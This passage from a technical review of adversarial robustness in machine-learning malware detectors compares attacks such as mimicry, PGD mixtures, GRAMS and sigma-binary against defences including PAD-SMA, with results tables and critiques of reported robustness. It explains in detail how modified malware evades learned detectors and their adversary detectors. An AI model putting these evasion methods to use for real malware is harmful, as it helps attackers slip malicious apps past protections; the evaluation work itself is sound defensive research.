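The invented detector from the first section flags scores above 1. An attack might lower a malware sample's score from 5 to −0.5 by adding the camera, calendar and wallpaper features. Removing the camera feature raises the score to 0.5, which still counts as benign, so the pointwise attack drops it. Removing either of the others would then push the score above 1, so both stay. The attack ends with two additions, the true minimum for this sample. Against a neural network, the pointwise attack can stop too early, because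 removing two features together may keep the sample classified as benign even when removing either alone would not.

Li and Li ran the pointwise attack on the output of Mimicry×30, and it evaded detection slightly more often than Mimicry×30 alone. This is odd because the pointwise attack is meant to trim vectors that already evade. The printed algorithm suggests that the gain comes from starting vectors that are still detected, since the attack keeps any restoration that makes such a vector evasive.

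### Adding features, removing features and the size of the allowed set

Four of Li and Li's ten gradient-based attacks can only add features: BGA, BCA, the 2016 attack and its close relative JSMA. The PGD attacks, single-step FGSM and the older GDKDE are also allowed to remove features that an attacker could plausibly hide, such as names the developer chose. The attacks may not add or remove used permissions, because these depend on other features.

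Li and Li prove that a larger set of allowed changes can't weaken an attack. Write h(M; x) for the vector that attack h produces from x when it may use the changes in M. If every change in M is also in N, then

L(h(M; x)) ≤ L(h(N; x))

The proof is that any vector the attack finds with M is also available with N, so the most damaging vector in N is at least as damaging. But the proof requires h to find that vector, and an inexact search can do worse with the extra options than without them. Li and Li acknowledge this condition, and report that the PGD attacks followed the theorem well in preliminary experiments.

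On Podschwadt and Takabi's adversarially trained network, the removal-only attack succeeded 100% of the time and the alternating attack, which both adds and removes features, 25.5%. An attacker allowed to do both can still choose only to remove features, so an exact search with the same number of changes would have done at least as well with both allowed as with removals alone.

According to Li and Li's *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware*, PGD-ℓ1 becomes BCA when it may only add features, so comparing the two attacks shows the effect of allowing removals. On Drebin, the rFGSM-trained network had 60.8% robust accuracy against BCA and 41.5% against PGD-ℓ1, a drop of 19 points. The mixture-trained network's accuracy dropped only two points, from 92.0% to 90.1%.

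BCA also performs much better in Li and Li's Drebin test than in 2018, when it got 41.7% of malware past an undefended network and the 2016 attack got 99.7% past. In their test, an undefended network detects none of the malware modified by either attack. The *Framework* paper describes BCA as flipping only 0s to 1s, which fits the previous section's explanation that the 2018 formula wasted iterations on the malware's original features.

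### Twenty-six attacks on six detectors

Li and Li tested on Drebin (5,615 malicious and 42,333 benign apps) and on newer apps from Androzoo, a public app archive (15,467 malicious and 91,295 benign apps from late 2017). They kept the 10,000 most frequent features and attacked 800 malware samples from each set.

They compared six detectors. One had no defence, and three were adversarially trained, one each against rFGSM, PGD-Adam and the "max" mixture of four PGD attacks. The fifth was an ensemble of five networks trained together against that mixture. The sixth was a diversified ensemble, in which all members but one also trained against an attack of their own and the last learned from unmodified apps.

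Besides the ten gradient-based attacks, the battery contains four gradient-free attacks, five obfuscation techniques applied to the app files, three mixtures, and four transfer attacks, which reuse vectors made against the other detectors. The attacks that change one feature at a time ran for up to 100 iterations, and most of the others ran for 1,000.

The tables give robust accuracy in percent for some of the attacks. GDKDE follows the gradient but also moves the feature vector towards regions where benign apps are common, so it resembles a mimicry attack.

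**Drebin**

| Attack | Undefended | rFGSM | Adam | Mixture | Ensemble | Diversified ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6 | 97.3 | 96.6 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 98.3 |
| 2016 attack | 0.0 | 58.5 | 63.6 | 92.0 | 88.3 | 89.9 |
| GDKDE | 0.0 | 66.8 | 78.1 | 70.1 | 76.1 | 71.1 |
| Mimicry×30 | 10.6 | 62.1 | 60.8 | 80.4 | 83.0 | 77.8 |
| "Max" of four PGDs | 0.0 | 30.1 | 45.0 | 71.1 | 71.0 | 79.6 |
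| Iterated "max" | 0.0 | 22.8 | 15.0 | 65.1 | 38.3 | 52.8 |
| Iterated "max" with GDKDE | 0.0 | 4.5 | 14.9 | 63.1 | 36.1 | 51.0 |

**Androzoo**

| Attack | Undefended | rFGSM | Adam | Mixture | Ensemble | Diversified ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.8 | 98.1 | 98.6 | 98.8 | 98.3 | 98.1 |
| 2016 attack | 22.6 | 39.0 | 26.0 | 92.3 | 89.3 | 89.4 |
| GDKDE | 1.1 | 10.4 | 2.6 | 30.6 | 54.5 | 50.9 |
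| Mimicry×30 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 22.9 | 48.9 | 46.3 |
| "Max" of four PGDs | 22.6 | 37.3 | 26.0 | 42.3 | 83.9 | 82.8 |
| Iterated "max" | 22.6 | 36.0 | 25.8 | 29.8 | 59.6 | 72.8 |
| Iterated "max" with GDKDE | 0.6 | 3.1 | 0.3 | 19.1 | 36.5 | 30.1 |

Training against the mixture greatly improved robustness to the simpler attacks. The mixture-trained network kept at least 90% robust accuracy on Drebin against 19 of the 26 attacks. But none of the six detectors withstood mimicry or the iterated mixtures. The best result against Mimicry×30 was 83.0% on Drebin and 48.9% on Androzoo, and the best against the iterated mixture with GDKDE was 63.1% and 36.5%. Li and Li suggest that mimicry and GDKDE produce vectors distributed much like those of benign apps, which leaves a learned detector little to distinguish them by.

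Combining attacks greatly reduced the robust accuracy of the rFGSM-trained network. On Drebin, the four PGD attacks individually left it with between 41.5% and 96.0% robust accuracy. Choosing the best of the four for each sample lowered this to 30.1%, and iterating this mixture lowered it to 22.8%. GDKDE alone left 66.8%, but adding it to the iterated mixture lowered robust accuracy to 4.5%.

Mimicry attacks also became stronger with more search effort. Against the mixture-trained network on Androzoo, imitating one benign app left 58.1% robust accuracy, while imitating 30 left 22.9%. Testing with only one app would therefore have more than doubled the reported robust accuracy. Against the undefended Androzoo network, imitating one app got all but 0.1% of the malware past the detector, whereas the 2016 attack and the mixtures without GDKDE all left 22.6% detected.

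Under the strongest mixture, the plain ensemble was 27 points worse than the single mixture-trained network on Drebin but 17 points better on Androzoo. Li and Li predict from their analysis that an ensemble helps only if its members are already robust. The defences also increased false alarms. On Drebin, the undefended network flagged 0.32% of benign apps, the mixture-trained network 3.66% and the plain ensemble 4.96%. Some of the gain in robust accuracy may come from flagging more apps in general.

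These figures don't share an attack budget. Against the undefended Drebin network, JSMA changed 4.5 features on average and PGD-ℓ∞ changed 2,773. The iterated mixture with GDKDE changed 2,600 features on that network, 53 on the Adam-trained network and 45 on the diversified ensemble. The tables therefore can't show how the detectors would rank if an attacker could change only ten features.

Some of the evasive vectors may not correspond to working programs. Li and Li rebuilt ten modified apps and ran them in an emulator. Two of the originals did not run even before modification. Of the other eight, three ran after modification, two installed but failed to run, and three could not be installed. This check is small, but it is a reason to treat the results as evidence of robustness in feature space only.

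### Searching directly over zeros and ones

PGD and rFGSM search among fractional values and then round, so the rounded vector may have a much lower loss than the fractional one. *The Robust Malware Detection Challenge and Greedy Random Accelerated Multi-Bit Search* (Verwer, Nadeem and colleagues, 2020) describes GRAMS, an attack that keeps every feature at 0 or 1 and checks the loss after each change. Verwer, Nadeem and colleagues developed it for a contest in which nine teams submitted modified malware or trained detectors without seeing their opponents' entries. GRAMS won the attack track and tied for first place in the defence track.

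The contest used the 22,761 Windows function features from 2018 and allowed only additions to the original malware. GRAMS works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current vector, and ignore the malware's original features.
2. Flip the k features with the largest gradients. At the start, k is 8.
3. Run the detector on the new vector. If the loss has risen, keep the vector and double k. Otherwise go back to the previous vector and halve k.
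4. Stop when flipping a single feature no longer raises the loss.

Here k is the number of features flipped in one step, and the total number of flips has no cap. Six successful steps in a row flip 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 + 128 + 256 = 504 features. Verwer and colleagues say that reaching a local optimum sometimes takes hundreds of flips, but they don't give the average number of features changed.

The search can stop at a vector that no single flip improves, although a pair of flips would. Two variants address this. One makes random jumps of 1 to 20 features from the stopping point, then runs the search again. The other repeats the search from ten starting points, which it draws at random using the feature frequencies of benign programs. This table gives the percentage of malware that evaded each network:

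| Trained against | No attack | rFGSM | GRAMS | GRAMS with jumps | GRAMS with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rFGSM | 7.2 | 8.0 | 42.4 | 63.6 | 61.7 |
| BGA | 6.3 | 19.9 | 53.8 | 62.9 | 90.8 |
| GRAMS | 5.3 | 6.7 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 22.2 |
| GRAMS with jumps | 8.1 | 8.5 | 9.2 | 9.8 | 16.0 |
| GRAMS with restarts | 16.3 | 16.4 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.2 |

rFGSM raises the share of malware that the rFGSM-trained network misses by less than one percentage point. GRAMS with jumps gets 63.6% of the malware past the same network. rFGSM could have reached each of those vectors, since it had no cap either. Restarts raise the evasion rate on the BGA-trained network from 53.8% to 90.8%.

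The contest provides stronger evidence. One team submitted AME-AT, a detector that combines several networks. The organisers attacked it with rFGSM, BGA and the 2016 attack, all with full knowledge of the model, and at most 6.3% of the malware evaded it. The GRAMS team prepared its vectors without seeing AME-AT, and 44.3% of them evaded it.

GRAMS's lead over the 2016 attack is probably smaller on other networks. The contest's evasion table has the same figures for the rFGSM-trained baseline as for AME-AT under the first five tests, which looks like a copying error. The paper also gives F1 scores, which combine missed malware and false alarms. If the test set has equal numbers of malicious and benign programs, these scores imply that about 52% of the malware evaded the baseline under the 2016 attack and about 61% under GRAMS. The same calculation reproduces AME-AT's listed figure for GRAMS.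 On the baseline, then, the 2016 attack's simple one-feature-at-a-time search achieved most of GRAMS's evasion rate, and both attacks did far better than rFGSM.

The other winner of the defence track was a network without negative weights, so adding features can only raise its malware score. It missed 5.4% of unmodified malware, and none of the three full-knowledge attacks increased that rate. Its F1 score on unmodified programs was 0.883, compared with 0.905 for the GRAMS-trained network.

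### The worst case for each sample

The mixture-trained Drebin network has an average robust accuracy of 89% over Li and Li's 26 attacks. Five of those attacks are obfuscations that use no information about the detector, and three others (the 2016 attack, JSMA and BCA) are nearly identical to one another. Adding more weak attacks would raise the average without changing the detector. An attacker has no reason to use a method that fails, so the 63.1% under the strongest mixture is much closer to the detector's true robust accuracy.

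Even 63.1% is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because it comes from one attack applied to all 800 samples. The pointwise attack evaded this network on 20.8% of the samples. Robust accuracy against the two attacks together is therefore between 42.4%, if the pointwise attack succeeded only on samples where the mixture had failed, and 63.1%, if it succeeded only where the mixture had too. Li and Li don't report the overlap. Other attacks in the battery may have evaded on more samples, so robust accuracy against all 26 could be below 42.4%. Later attacks can lower it further, and Jafari and Shameli-Sendi evaded a mixture-trained network on 97% of samples from a different dataset when they set no budget.

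Goodfellow points out that researchers who combine attacks sample by sample can keep the smallest successful change for each sample instead of the one with the highest loss. Sorting the samples by the size of that change produces a curve of evasion against budget for the whole set of attacks. The "max" attack can't provide this curve because it selects a change of 2,000 features over a change of five whenever the larger change has a higher loss.

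## 2023: The claim of 83% accuracy against 27 attacks

Li and Li's mixture-trained network became easier to evade when the attacker repeated the mixture, because the longer search found evasive vectors that the training attack had missed. In 2023, Li and colleagues tried to remove this weakness with a detector called PAD-SMA. They reasoned that if the training attack provably comes close to the worst vector within reach, a longer search at test time can find little that is worse. They report in their abstract that PAD-SMA's accuracy is above 83.45% against 27 evasion attacks.

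### A second detector and a third verdict

PAD-SMA consists of two neural networks that read the same binary feature vector. One is a malware detector with two layers of 200 neurons. The other is an adversary detector, which gives each vector x a score ψ(x) that should be high when someone has manipulated the program. A malicious verdict from the malware detector stands regardless of the score. A benign verdict stands only if the score is at or below a threshold τ. Otherwise it becomes "not sure", and the app goes to further analysis.

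Li and colleagues set the threshold τ so that the adversary detector rejects 5% of the unmodified apps in a validation set. An attack succeeds only if the malware detector outputs "benign" and the adversary detector's score is at or below τ, so a "not sure" verdict on malware counts as a detection.

The paper's figure for PAD-SMA's loss of accuracy on unmodified apps leaves out the "not sure" verdicts, because it measures the malware detector alone. On Malscan, a collection of about 23,000 Android apps from 2011 to 2018, that detector is 95.54% accurate, 2.16 points below the undefended network's 97.70%. It flags 8.58% of benign apps, against 2.73% for the undefended network. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi later trained their own copy and measured 7.86% false alarms when they set the "not sure" apps aside and 10.43% when they treated them as malicious. A company that wants the published robustness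 has to accept the higher rate or pay someone to examine the undecided apps.

### Why the adversary detector is convex

During training, the attack looks for the vector x′ with the highest value of

J(x′) = L(x′) − λψ(x′)

Here L is the malware detector's loss, and λ sets how strongly the attack avoids a high adversary score. Gradient steps can get stuck if J has many peaks, but if J is concave, shaped like a single dome, they lead to the maximum from any starting point.

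Subtracting a steep enough quadratic from a bumpy function makes it concave. For example, the second derivative of L(x) = sin 3x varies between −9 and 9. Subtracting λx² lowers the second derivative by 2λ, so the result is concave everywhere once λ is at least 4.5. With a smaller λ, a search can still get stuck on one of the bumps.

The adversary detector supplies the convex function. Amos, Xu and Kolter (2016) proved in *Input Convex Neural Networks* that a network's output is convex in its input if the weights between its hidden layers are non-negative and its activation functions are convex and non-decreasing. Direct connections from the input to each layer may have either sign. Li and colleagues use a network of this type with two hidden layers of 200 neurons. In the malware detector, they replace the usual ReLU activation with the smooth ELU, because ReLU's slope jumps at zero and no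 convex function, however strongly curved, can cancel that jump.

The approach comes from *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017), which penalizes the distance between the altered input and the original. Sinha and colleagues point out that a penalty heavy enough to make the search easy corresponds to a small amount of robustness, since it keeps the simulated attacker close to the starting point. Li and colleagues use the adversary score as the penalty because malware authors don't need to keep their changes small. The trade-off remains, since a large λ confines the training attack to vectors that the adversary detector already classifies as normal. Li and colleagues tried seven values of λ between 0.001 and 1,000 and chose 1.

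### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem bounds how much of the possible gain the search leaves unclaimed. Write x* for the best vector, x for the original malware and x′ for the vector that the search reaches after T steps over m features. Then

(J(x*) − J(x′)) / (J(x*) − J(x)) ≤ exp( −(T/m) · (λp − a) / (λq + a) )

The constant a is the largest curvature of the malware detector's loss, and p and q are the smallest and largest curvatures of ψ. The theorem requires λp > a, so λψ must curve more sharply than the loss in every direction. The theorem also lets features take any value between 0 and 1.

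The guarantee is very weak at the scale of the experiments. The fraction with p and q is always below 1, and the detectors use 10,000 features. With 50 steps, the number the paper gives for its other adversarially trained detectors, the bound is at best exp(−0.005), or 0.995. The search is therefore guaranteed only about 0.5% of the possible gain. Guaranteeing half would take at least 6,900 steps, and 99% at least 46,000. The real search probably does much better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

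The trained networks also fail the theorem's curvature condition, which requires J to curve downwards in every direction. Li and colleagues computed the curvature in every direction for 100 random apps from each dataset. Most values were close to zero, some were strongly negative, and on Malscan some were positive. Most are near zero because the two networks receive the 10,000 features only through about 600 weighted sums, which leaves J completely flat in at least 9,400 directions. A weaker theorem might allow flat directions, but the positive values on Malscan would still be a problem.

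Two more assumptions separate the proof from the experiments. The proof assumes an ideal step size at each step, while the experiments use fixed ones, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The best fractional vector may also become harmless after rounding. They expect the adversary detector to learn that fractional values are abnormal, but they also round each candidate before scoring it because this gave better robustness in their first experiments.

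A second theorem shows that the average gradient of the training loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√N over N updates to the detectors, down to a floor that depends on the error of the inner search. A small gradient means that training has settled, but the loss may still be high.

### Why this is not a certificate

The theorem compares one search with the best possible search on the same malware sample x. It does not certify x, which would require proving that no vector in S(x) gets a benign verdict with a score of at most τ. If the best vector evades both detectors and the search finds it, the theorem holds but the sample is still vulnerable. The theorem also applies to training samples, so it does not cover new malware.

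Even a perfect search for the highest J can miss an evasive vector. Suppose τ is 2 and an attacker can reach only two vectors. A loss above 0.69 means that the malware detector outputs "benign".

| Vector | Loss | Adversary score | J at λ = 1 | J at λ = 3 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 2 | −4 | Not sure |
| B | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −3.5 | Benign |

At λ = 1, the search returns A, which PAD-SMA detects, although B would have evaded it. The search returns B only when λ is above about 2.7. A detector trained at a single λ may therefore never be trained on B, and a fair test has to try many values of λ.

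Sinha and colleagues do obtain a different kind of certificate, an upper limit on the average loss over every distribution of inputs close to the real one, but it doesn't guarantee robustness for any individual program. Li and colleagues state their aim as "provable and effective robustness" on the code page for *Principled Adversarial Malware Detection*. Their proofs are about the convergence of training, and their robustness figures come from attacks.

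### How PAD-SMA learns

The adversary detector first learns to separate real apps from copies with heavy random noise, in which at least half of the features take their highest allowed value. This teaches it to recognise vectors with thousands of extra features but doesn't help it detect small changes. When Li and colleagues paired this noise-trained detector with an undefended malware detector, the pair caught only 0.9% of Malscan malware under the 2016 attack.

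PAD-SMA therefore trains both networks on attacked malware as well, using a stepwise mixture of attacks (SMA). At each step, the attack computes candidate moves with PGD-ℓ1, PGD-ℓ2 and PGD-ℓ∞, rounds the results, keeps the one with the highest J, and continues from there. Li and Li's "max" attack ran each method to the end before comparing them, so it couldn't change methods partway through a run.

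### The test and its missing budget

The tests use Malscan, with 11,583 malicious and 11,613 benign apps, and Drebin, with 5,560 malicious and 42,333 benign apps. Li and colleagues removed some features that attackers can easily change, such as package names, then cut the list to 10,000. They held back a fifth of each dataset for testing, about 3,100 malicious apps for Malscan and 1,100 for Drebin.

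The paper sets no cap on the number of changed features, on the grounds that a defender should withstand any change that keeps the malware working. The 2016 attack and BCA can still add at most 100 features, because they add one per iteration and stop after 100 iterations. PGD-ℓ1 runs for 500 iterations. rFGSM and PGD-ℓ∞ take steps of 0.02 and can change thousands of features. For PGD-ℓ2, the paper gives 200 steps of 0.002, which add up to at most 0.4, too little to raise a feature to the rounding threshold of 0.5. The actual step size was probably larger, since this attack got 96.5% of Drebin malware past the undefended network.

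As in Li and Li's tests, the PGD attacks and their mixtures can add features and remove some, such as calls to public functions that an attacker could hide, while BCA, BGA, rFGSM and the 2016 attack can only add features. The paper doesn't report how many features any attack changed, so its results can't be placed on a curve of robust accuracy against budget.

### Results against attackers who know both detectors

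An adaptive attack takes the adversary detector into account. Li and colleagues made their gradient attacks adaptive by maximising J instead of the loss alone, and searched over λ from 0.00001 to 100,000 for each sample. The mimicry attacks, which imitate benign apps without using gradients, could query both detectors.

They also ran five attacks based on the method in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021). This method improves one objective at a time, moving only in directions that leave the other unchanged to a first approximation. An attacker can then make a vector look more benign without raising its adversary score. On images, the method reduced the accuracy of four detection defences to 0%, and their detectors flagged none of the altered images.

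The table gives PAD-SMA's robust accuracy in percent.

| Adaptive attack | Malscan | Drebin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.65 | 97.64 |
| 2016 attack | 85.26 | 90.91 |
| BCA | 89.32 | 93.00 |
| BGA | 99.45 | 97.64 |
| rFGSM | 99.65 | 97.64 |
| PGD-ℓ1 | 84.87 | 89.72 |
| PGD-ℓ2 | 95.90 | 97.18 |
| PGD-ℓ∞ | 99.45 | 97.46 |
| "Max" mixture | 85.26 | 89.09 |
| Iterated "max" mixture | 83.45 | 88.73 |
| Stepwise mixture | 97.48 | 94.46 |
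| Each of the five orthogonal attacks | 99.65 | 97.64 |
| Mimicry×1 | 83.68 | 94.18 |
| Mimicry×10 | 59.94 | 81.18 |
| Mimicry×30 | 53.68 | 74.27 |

The result for the iterated mixture is a real advance over the earlier defence. In the same test, the mixture-trained network without an adversary detector had 47.1% accuracy on Malscan, and repeating the mixture lowered its accuracy by almost 15 points, compared with less than two for PAD-SMA. Li and colleagues attribute this to their convergence theory, but the theory guarantees a gain of 0.5%, which can't account for the difference. Training both networks on attacked malware is a likelier cause.

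On Malscan, the "max" mixture did slightly worse than PGD-ℓ1, one of its components. Choosing the vector with the highest loss is safe with a single two-class detector, but with two detectors, the adversary detector may flag the vector with the highest J, as with vector A in the example above. An evaluator should first keep any vector that evades both detectors, and compare scores only when none does.

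### The mimicry attacks outside the headline

The paper reports 31 attack runs on each dataset, 13 that ignore the adversary detector and 18 that target it. On Malscan, the two strongest mimicry attacks, which imitate 10 or 30 benign apps, appear in both groups. Robust accuracy in those four runs was between 53.68% and 69.13%. The lowest accuracy in the other 27 runs is 83.45%, the figure in the abstract. The headline figure of 81.18% under 30 attacks on Drebin excludes only the mimicry run that targets the detector and imitates 30 benign apps, which gave 74.27%.

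Li and colleagues name the exception in their introduction and say in their discussion that mimicry with 30 benign apps can evade every defence they tested. But the abstract gives the 27 attacks and the 83.45% without mentioning the exception, so anyone who reads only the abstract will overestimate the detector's robust accuracy by about 30 points. The count of 27 is also a poor measure of the test's strength, because eleven of those runs ignored the adversary detector and another six, the orthogonal attacks and rFGSM, did not change robust accuracy.

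The mimicry result alone limits robust accuracy on Malscan to 53.68%. Against mimicry and the iterated mixture together, it could be as low as about 37%, depending on how many samples evade detection under both attacks, which the paper doesn't report.

The training method may explain why mimicry works so well. PAD-SMA's training includes attacked malware but no attacked benign apps, so the adversary detector learns to give even unmodified malware higher scores than benign apps. Li and colleagues noticed this when they raised the rejection rate on Drebin from 1% to 10%. The F1 score fell from 90.82% to 79.54% because many of the additional rejected apps were malware that the malware detector would have caught. The adversary detector is therefore partly a second malware detector, and a vector that closely resembles a benign app can evade both.

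They tried two remedies on Drebin. Giving attacked malware ten times more weight in training raised robust accuracy against Mimicry×30 from 74.27% to 85.27%, but the F1 score on unmodified apps dropped to 78.06%. Ten extra rounds of training on mimicry vectors raised robust accuracy against the same attack to 83.64%, but also lowered accuracy on unmodified apps.

Some of the evasive vectors do correspond to working apps. Li and colleagues applied the changes from three attacks to real files and tested 100 random Drebin apps in an emulator, using a tool that generates random user actions. Of the 100 apps, 80 worked before modification and between 65 and 68 worked afterwards. PAD-SMA again performed worst against Mimicry×30.

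### Attackers who ignore the adversary detector

Li and colleagues call an attack oblivious when the attacker doesn't know about the adversary detector and tries only to fool the malware detector. The table gives PAD-SMA's robust accuracy, in percent, against oblivious and adaptive versions of the same attacks.

| Attack | Malscan, oblivious | Malscan, adaptive | Drebin, oblivious | Drebin, adaptive |
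|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Max" mixture | 99.65 | 85.26 | 97.64 | 89.09 |
| Iterated "max" mixture | 99.65 | 83.45 | 97.64 | 88.73 |
| Stepwise mixture | 96.68 | 97.48 | 94.27 | 94.46 |
| Mimicry×1 | 83.68 | 83.68 | 94.18 | 94.18 |
| Mimicry×10 | 69.13 | 59.94 | 84.18 | 81.18 |
| Mimicry×30 | 65.45 | 53.68 | 81.27 | 74.27 |

Mimicry with one benign app gives the same result in both versions because the attacker has only one altered vector to submit. With 30 apps, an attacker who can query both detectors picks a vector that passes both, and robust accuracy on Malscan falls by another 12 points.

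The stepwise mixture did slightly worse when it targeted the adversary detector. An attacker with full knowledge can always ignore some of that knowledge, so a well-run adaptive attack should never do worse than the oblivious version. The adaptive search therefore missed vectors that a simpler search had found, and 97.48% overstates PAD-SMA's resistance to this attack.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested ten methods for detecting manipulated images. When the attacker was unaware of the defence, two of the methods caught about 98% of altered images of handwritten digits. When the attacker targeted those two defences, the attack succeeded every time, with changes to the images only about 10% larger on average. Attacks designed to evade the defence defeated all ten methods.

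A defence that fails against an unaware attacker will also fail against an informed one, so the oblivious test is useful for rejecting weak defences. PAD-SMA's 99.65% against the oblivious mixtures shows only that these attacks, which target the malware detector alone, rarely get past the malware and adversary detectors together. It gives no estimate for an attacker who has read the paper or downloaded the code. The adaptive figures apply to that attacker, but only as upper bounds on accuracy. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi later ran a stronger attack on their own copy of PAD-SMA. It evaded detection on 3.32% of Malscan malware when it ignored the adversary detector and on 94.56% when it targeted that detector.

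## 2025: A stronger binary attack re-tests the defences

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's sigma-binary attack searches for evasive vectors that change as few features as possible, so a single run per app gives a success rate at every budget. In 2025 they used it to re-test eight detectors, including PAD-SMA and the networks trained against rFGSM and against Li and Li's mixture of attacks. They also re-ran several older attacks, which did far better against PAD-SMA than attacks of the same name did in 2023.

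### What sigma-binary optimises

Like PGD, sigma-binary lets features take fractional values and follows a gradient. PGD looks for the highest loss, however many features that takes. Sigma-binary looks for the change δ to a malware vector x that minimises

C · E(x + δ) + (1/m) · Σⱼ δⱼ² / (δⱼ² + σ)

E is large while the detectors still flag the candidate and shrinks as the candidate gets closer to being classified as benign. The sum approximates the number of changed features, m is the total number of features, and C sets the relative weight of the two terms. If C is too low, changing nothing minimises the objective. If it is too high, the attack changes more features than it needs to. An outer loop therefore repeats the search with different values of C.

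For a defence with an adversary detector, E has separate parts for the malware detector and the adversary detector, each with a minimum value. Once a candidate has passed the malware detector by a set margin, making it look even more benign does not lower E further. In the 2023 attacks on PAD-SMA, a very high loss could outweigh a failing score from the adversary detector, as with vector A in the previous section's example. Sigma-binary would choose vector B, which passes both detectors, as long as B clears the margins.

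An exact count of changed features would give the search no direction, because it jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a feature moves at all. The formula replaces the jump with a steep slope, and σ controls the steepness. With σ at an illustrative 0.01, the cost of moving one feature is:

| Size of the change | Squared change | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
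| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 |

The CW attack, which Carlini and Wagner designed for images, minimises the sum of squared changes. One full change and a hundred changes of 0.1 therefore add the same amount to that sum, although ordinary rounding would erase all hundred small changes. Sigma-binary uses an approximate count of changes, under which the hundred small changes add about fifty times as much as the full one. It therefore favours a few large changes, which survive rounding. It also resets every change below a threshold to zero. The threshold rises while the candidate evades detection, which removes more changes, and falls while the candidate is detected.

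A fractional candidate that only just evades may fail after rounding, so sigma-binary adjusts its confidence margin. The margin starts small so that the search gets past the detectors early. Once the loss settles, the margin can vary between −α and +α. A positive margin pushes the candidate further past the decision boundary, so that rounding can move it back somewhat without undoing the evasion. When the candidate already evades, the algorithm sets a negative margin, which lets the candidate move back towards the boundary and drop some of its changes. The rounded version may then still evade with fewer changes.

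Sigma-binary also rounds its candidate at every iteration and keeps the evasive binary vector with the fewest changes so far. The PGD attacks that Li and colleagues describe round only once, after the last iteration. Over 10,000 iterations, sigma-binary tests up to 10,000 binary vectors for each value of C, while PGD tests one. This could matter especially for PAD-SMA, because its designers expected the adversary detector to treat fractional values as abnormal. A binary vector may pass both detectors even if nearby fractional vectors don't.

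### Rounding one feature at a time

Ordinary rounding converts all features at once and gives the attack a single vector to submit. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's prioritised rounding produces a series of vectors:

1. Start from the unmodified malware vector.
2. Rank the features by how far the fractional attack moved them, and drop those that moved less than a cut-off.
3. Set the highest-ranked remaining feature to its new value and run the detector.
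4. Stop if the detector outputs "benign". Otherwise, go on to the next feature.

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi write that the ranking combines the size of the change with the feature's importance to the model's decision. Their printed algorithm sorts by size alone, so importance affects the ranking only because the gradient tends to move influential features further.

In the invented five-feature detector from the first section, the malware scores 5, and scores above 1 count as malicious. Suppose a fractional attack moves the wallpaper feature (weight −2.5) to 1, the camera feature (−1) to 0.9 and the calendar feature (−2) to 0.4. The fractional vector scores 0.8 and evades. Rounding at 0.5 drops the calendar feature, which raises the score to 1.5, so the detector catches the malware. Randomised rounding adds the calendar feature 40% of the time, and the vector evades only in those cases. Prioritised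 rounding adds the wallpaper, then the camera, then the calendar, and stops at a score of −0.5, which evades.

Sigma-binary used three additions, though wallpaper and calendar alone would have been enough. It has no trimming pass like the pointwise attack's, which would have removed the camera feature. Rounding many different candidates makes up for some of this, but its success rates at small budgets may still be too low.

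For a given fractional vector and a single detector, prioritised rounding can't do worse than rounding at 0.5, provided its cut-off is no higher than 0.5. It adds features largest first, so it either evades the detector with fewer changes or reaches the vector that ordinary rounding would produce. It then tests that vector and continues if the vector fails.

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi compared the three methods on the output of two fractional attacks, CW and sigma-zero. Sigma-zero, the forerunner of sigma-binary, uses the same approximate count but has no binary constraint. They plotted success against budget for the undefended network, the rFGSM-trained and mixture-trained networks, and PAD-SMA. Prioritised rounding came closest to the fractional results for both attacks. For sigma-zero on the undefended network, its curve almost matches the fractional one, and randomised rounding did worst.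 For CW, all three methods fell well short of the fractional curve because CW makes small changes to many features. Even with prioritised rounding, CW evaded PAD-SMA on only 36.82% of the malware.

Results from fractional perturbations can be a poor guide to a binary detector. *Rapid degradation of linear Android Malware detection under white-box feature-space perturbations* (Irawan and Atmajaya, 2026) tested two linear detectors and an ensemble of both on static features from about 100,000 Android apps. When PGD could move each feature by up to 0.10, the F1 score fell by 68% to 84%. If a feature is a yes/no value, a change of 0.10 rounds back to the original, so these figures measure sensitivity to fractional inputs and can't be placed on a curve where the attack budget is the number of features changed.

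Irawan and Atmajaya also found that PGD consistently beat FGSM, its single-step version. This is odd for a single linear detector. When the change to each feature is limited separately, one full step against the sign of every weight is already the worst case, so extra steps should add nothing. Their FGSM may have been weaker than it needed to be.

### The set-up of the re-test

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi used Malscan and selected 10,000 features as in the 2023 test. They trained their own copies of the eight detectors, then attacked 3,104 malicious apps from the test set with 10,000 gradient steps per run. They tuned each attack's settings to each defence. For defences with an adversary detector, the outer loop tried four values of the penalty, for up to 40,000 steps per app.

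According to the paper, a fifth of the apps went to testing, but a fifth of Malscan's 11,583 malicious apps is about 2,317. The detectors' published miss rates fit a test set of 3,104 malicious apps better than one of 2,317, and the 2023 test also used about 3,100. The mismatch probably comes from an error in the description of the dataset or the split. If some of the attacked apps came from the training data instead, the detectors would probably look more robust than they are.

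Four of the eight detectors were not adversarially trained and relied on a second model to spot manipulated inputs. KDE checks for unusual activations in the network's last hidden layer, and DLA uses the activations of all layers. DNN+ adds an output class for outliers. ICNN is PAD-SMA's convex adversary detector without the adversarial training.

### Success at 10, 50 and unlimited changes

The table gives sigma-binary's success rate in percent when the attacker knows the whole defence. "Not sure" verdicts count as detections. False alarms are the share of unmodified benign apps that each defence flagged, and the median refers to the number of changes in successful attacks.

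| Defence | False alarms | k = 10 | k = 50 | Unlimited | Median changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 3.13 | 94.75 | 100 | 100 | 4 |
| rFGSM-trained | 6.45 | 51.35 | 92.01 | 99.45 | 10 |
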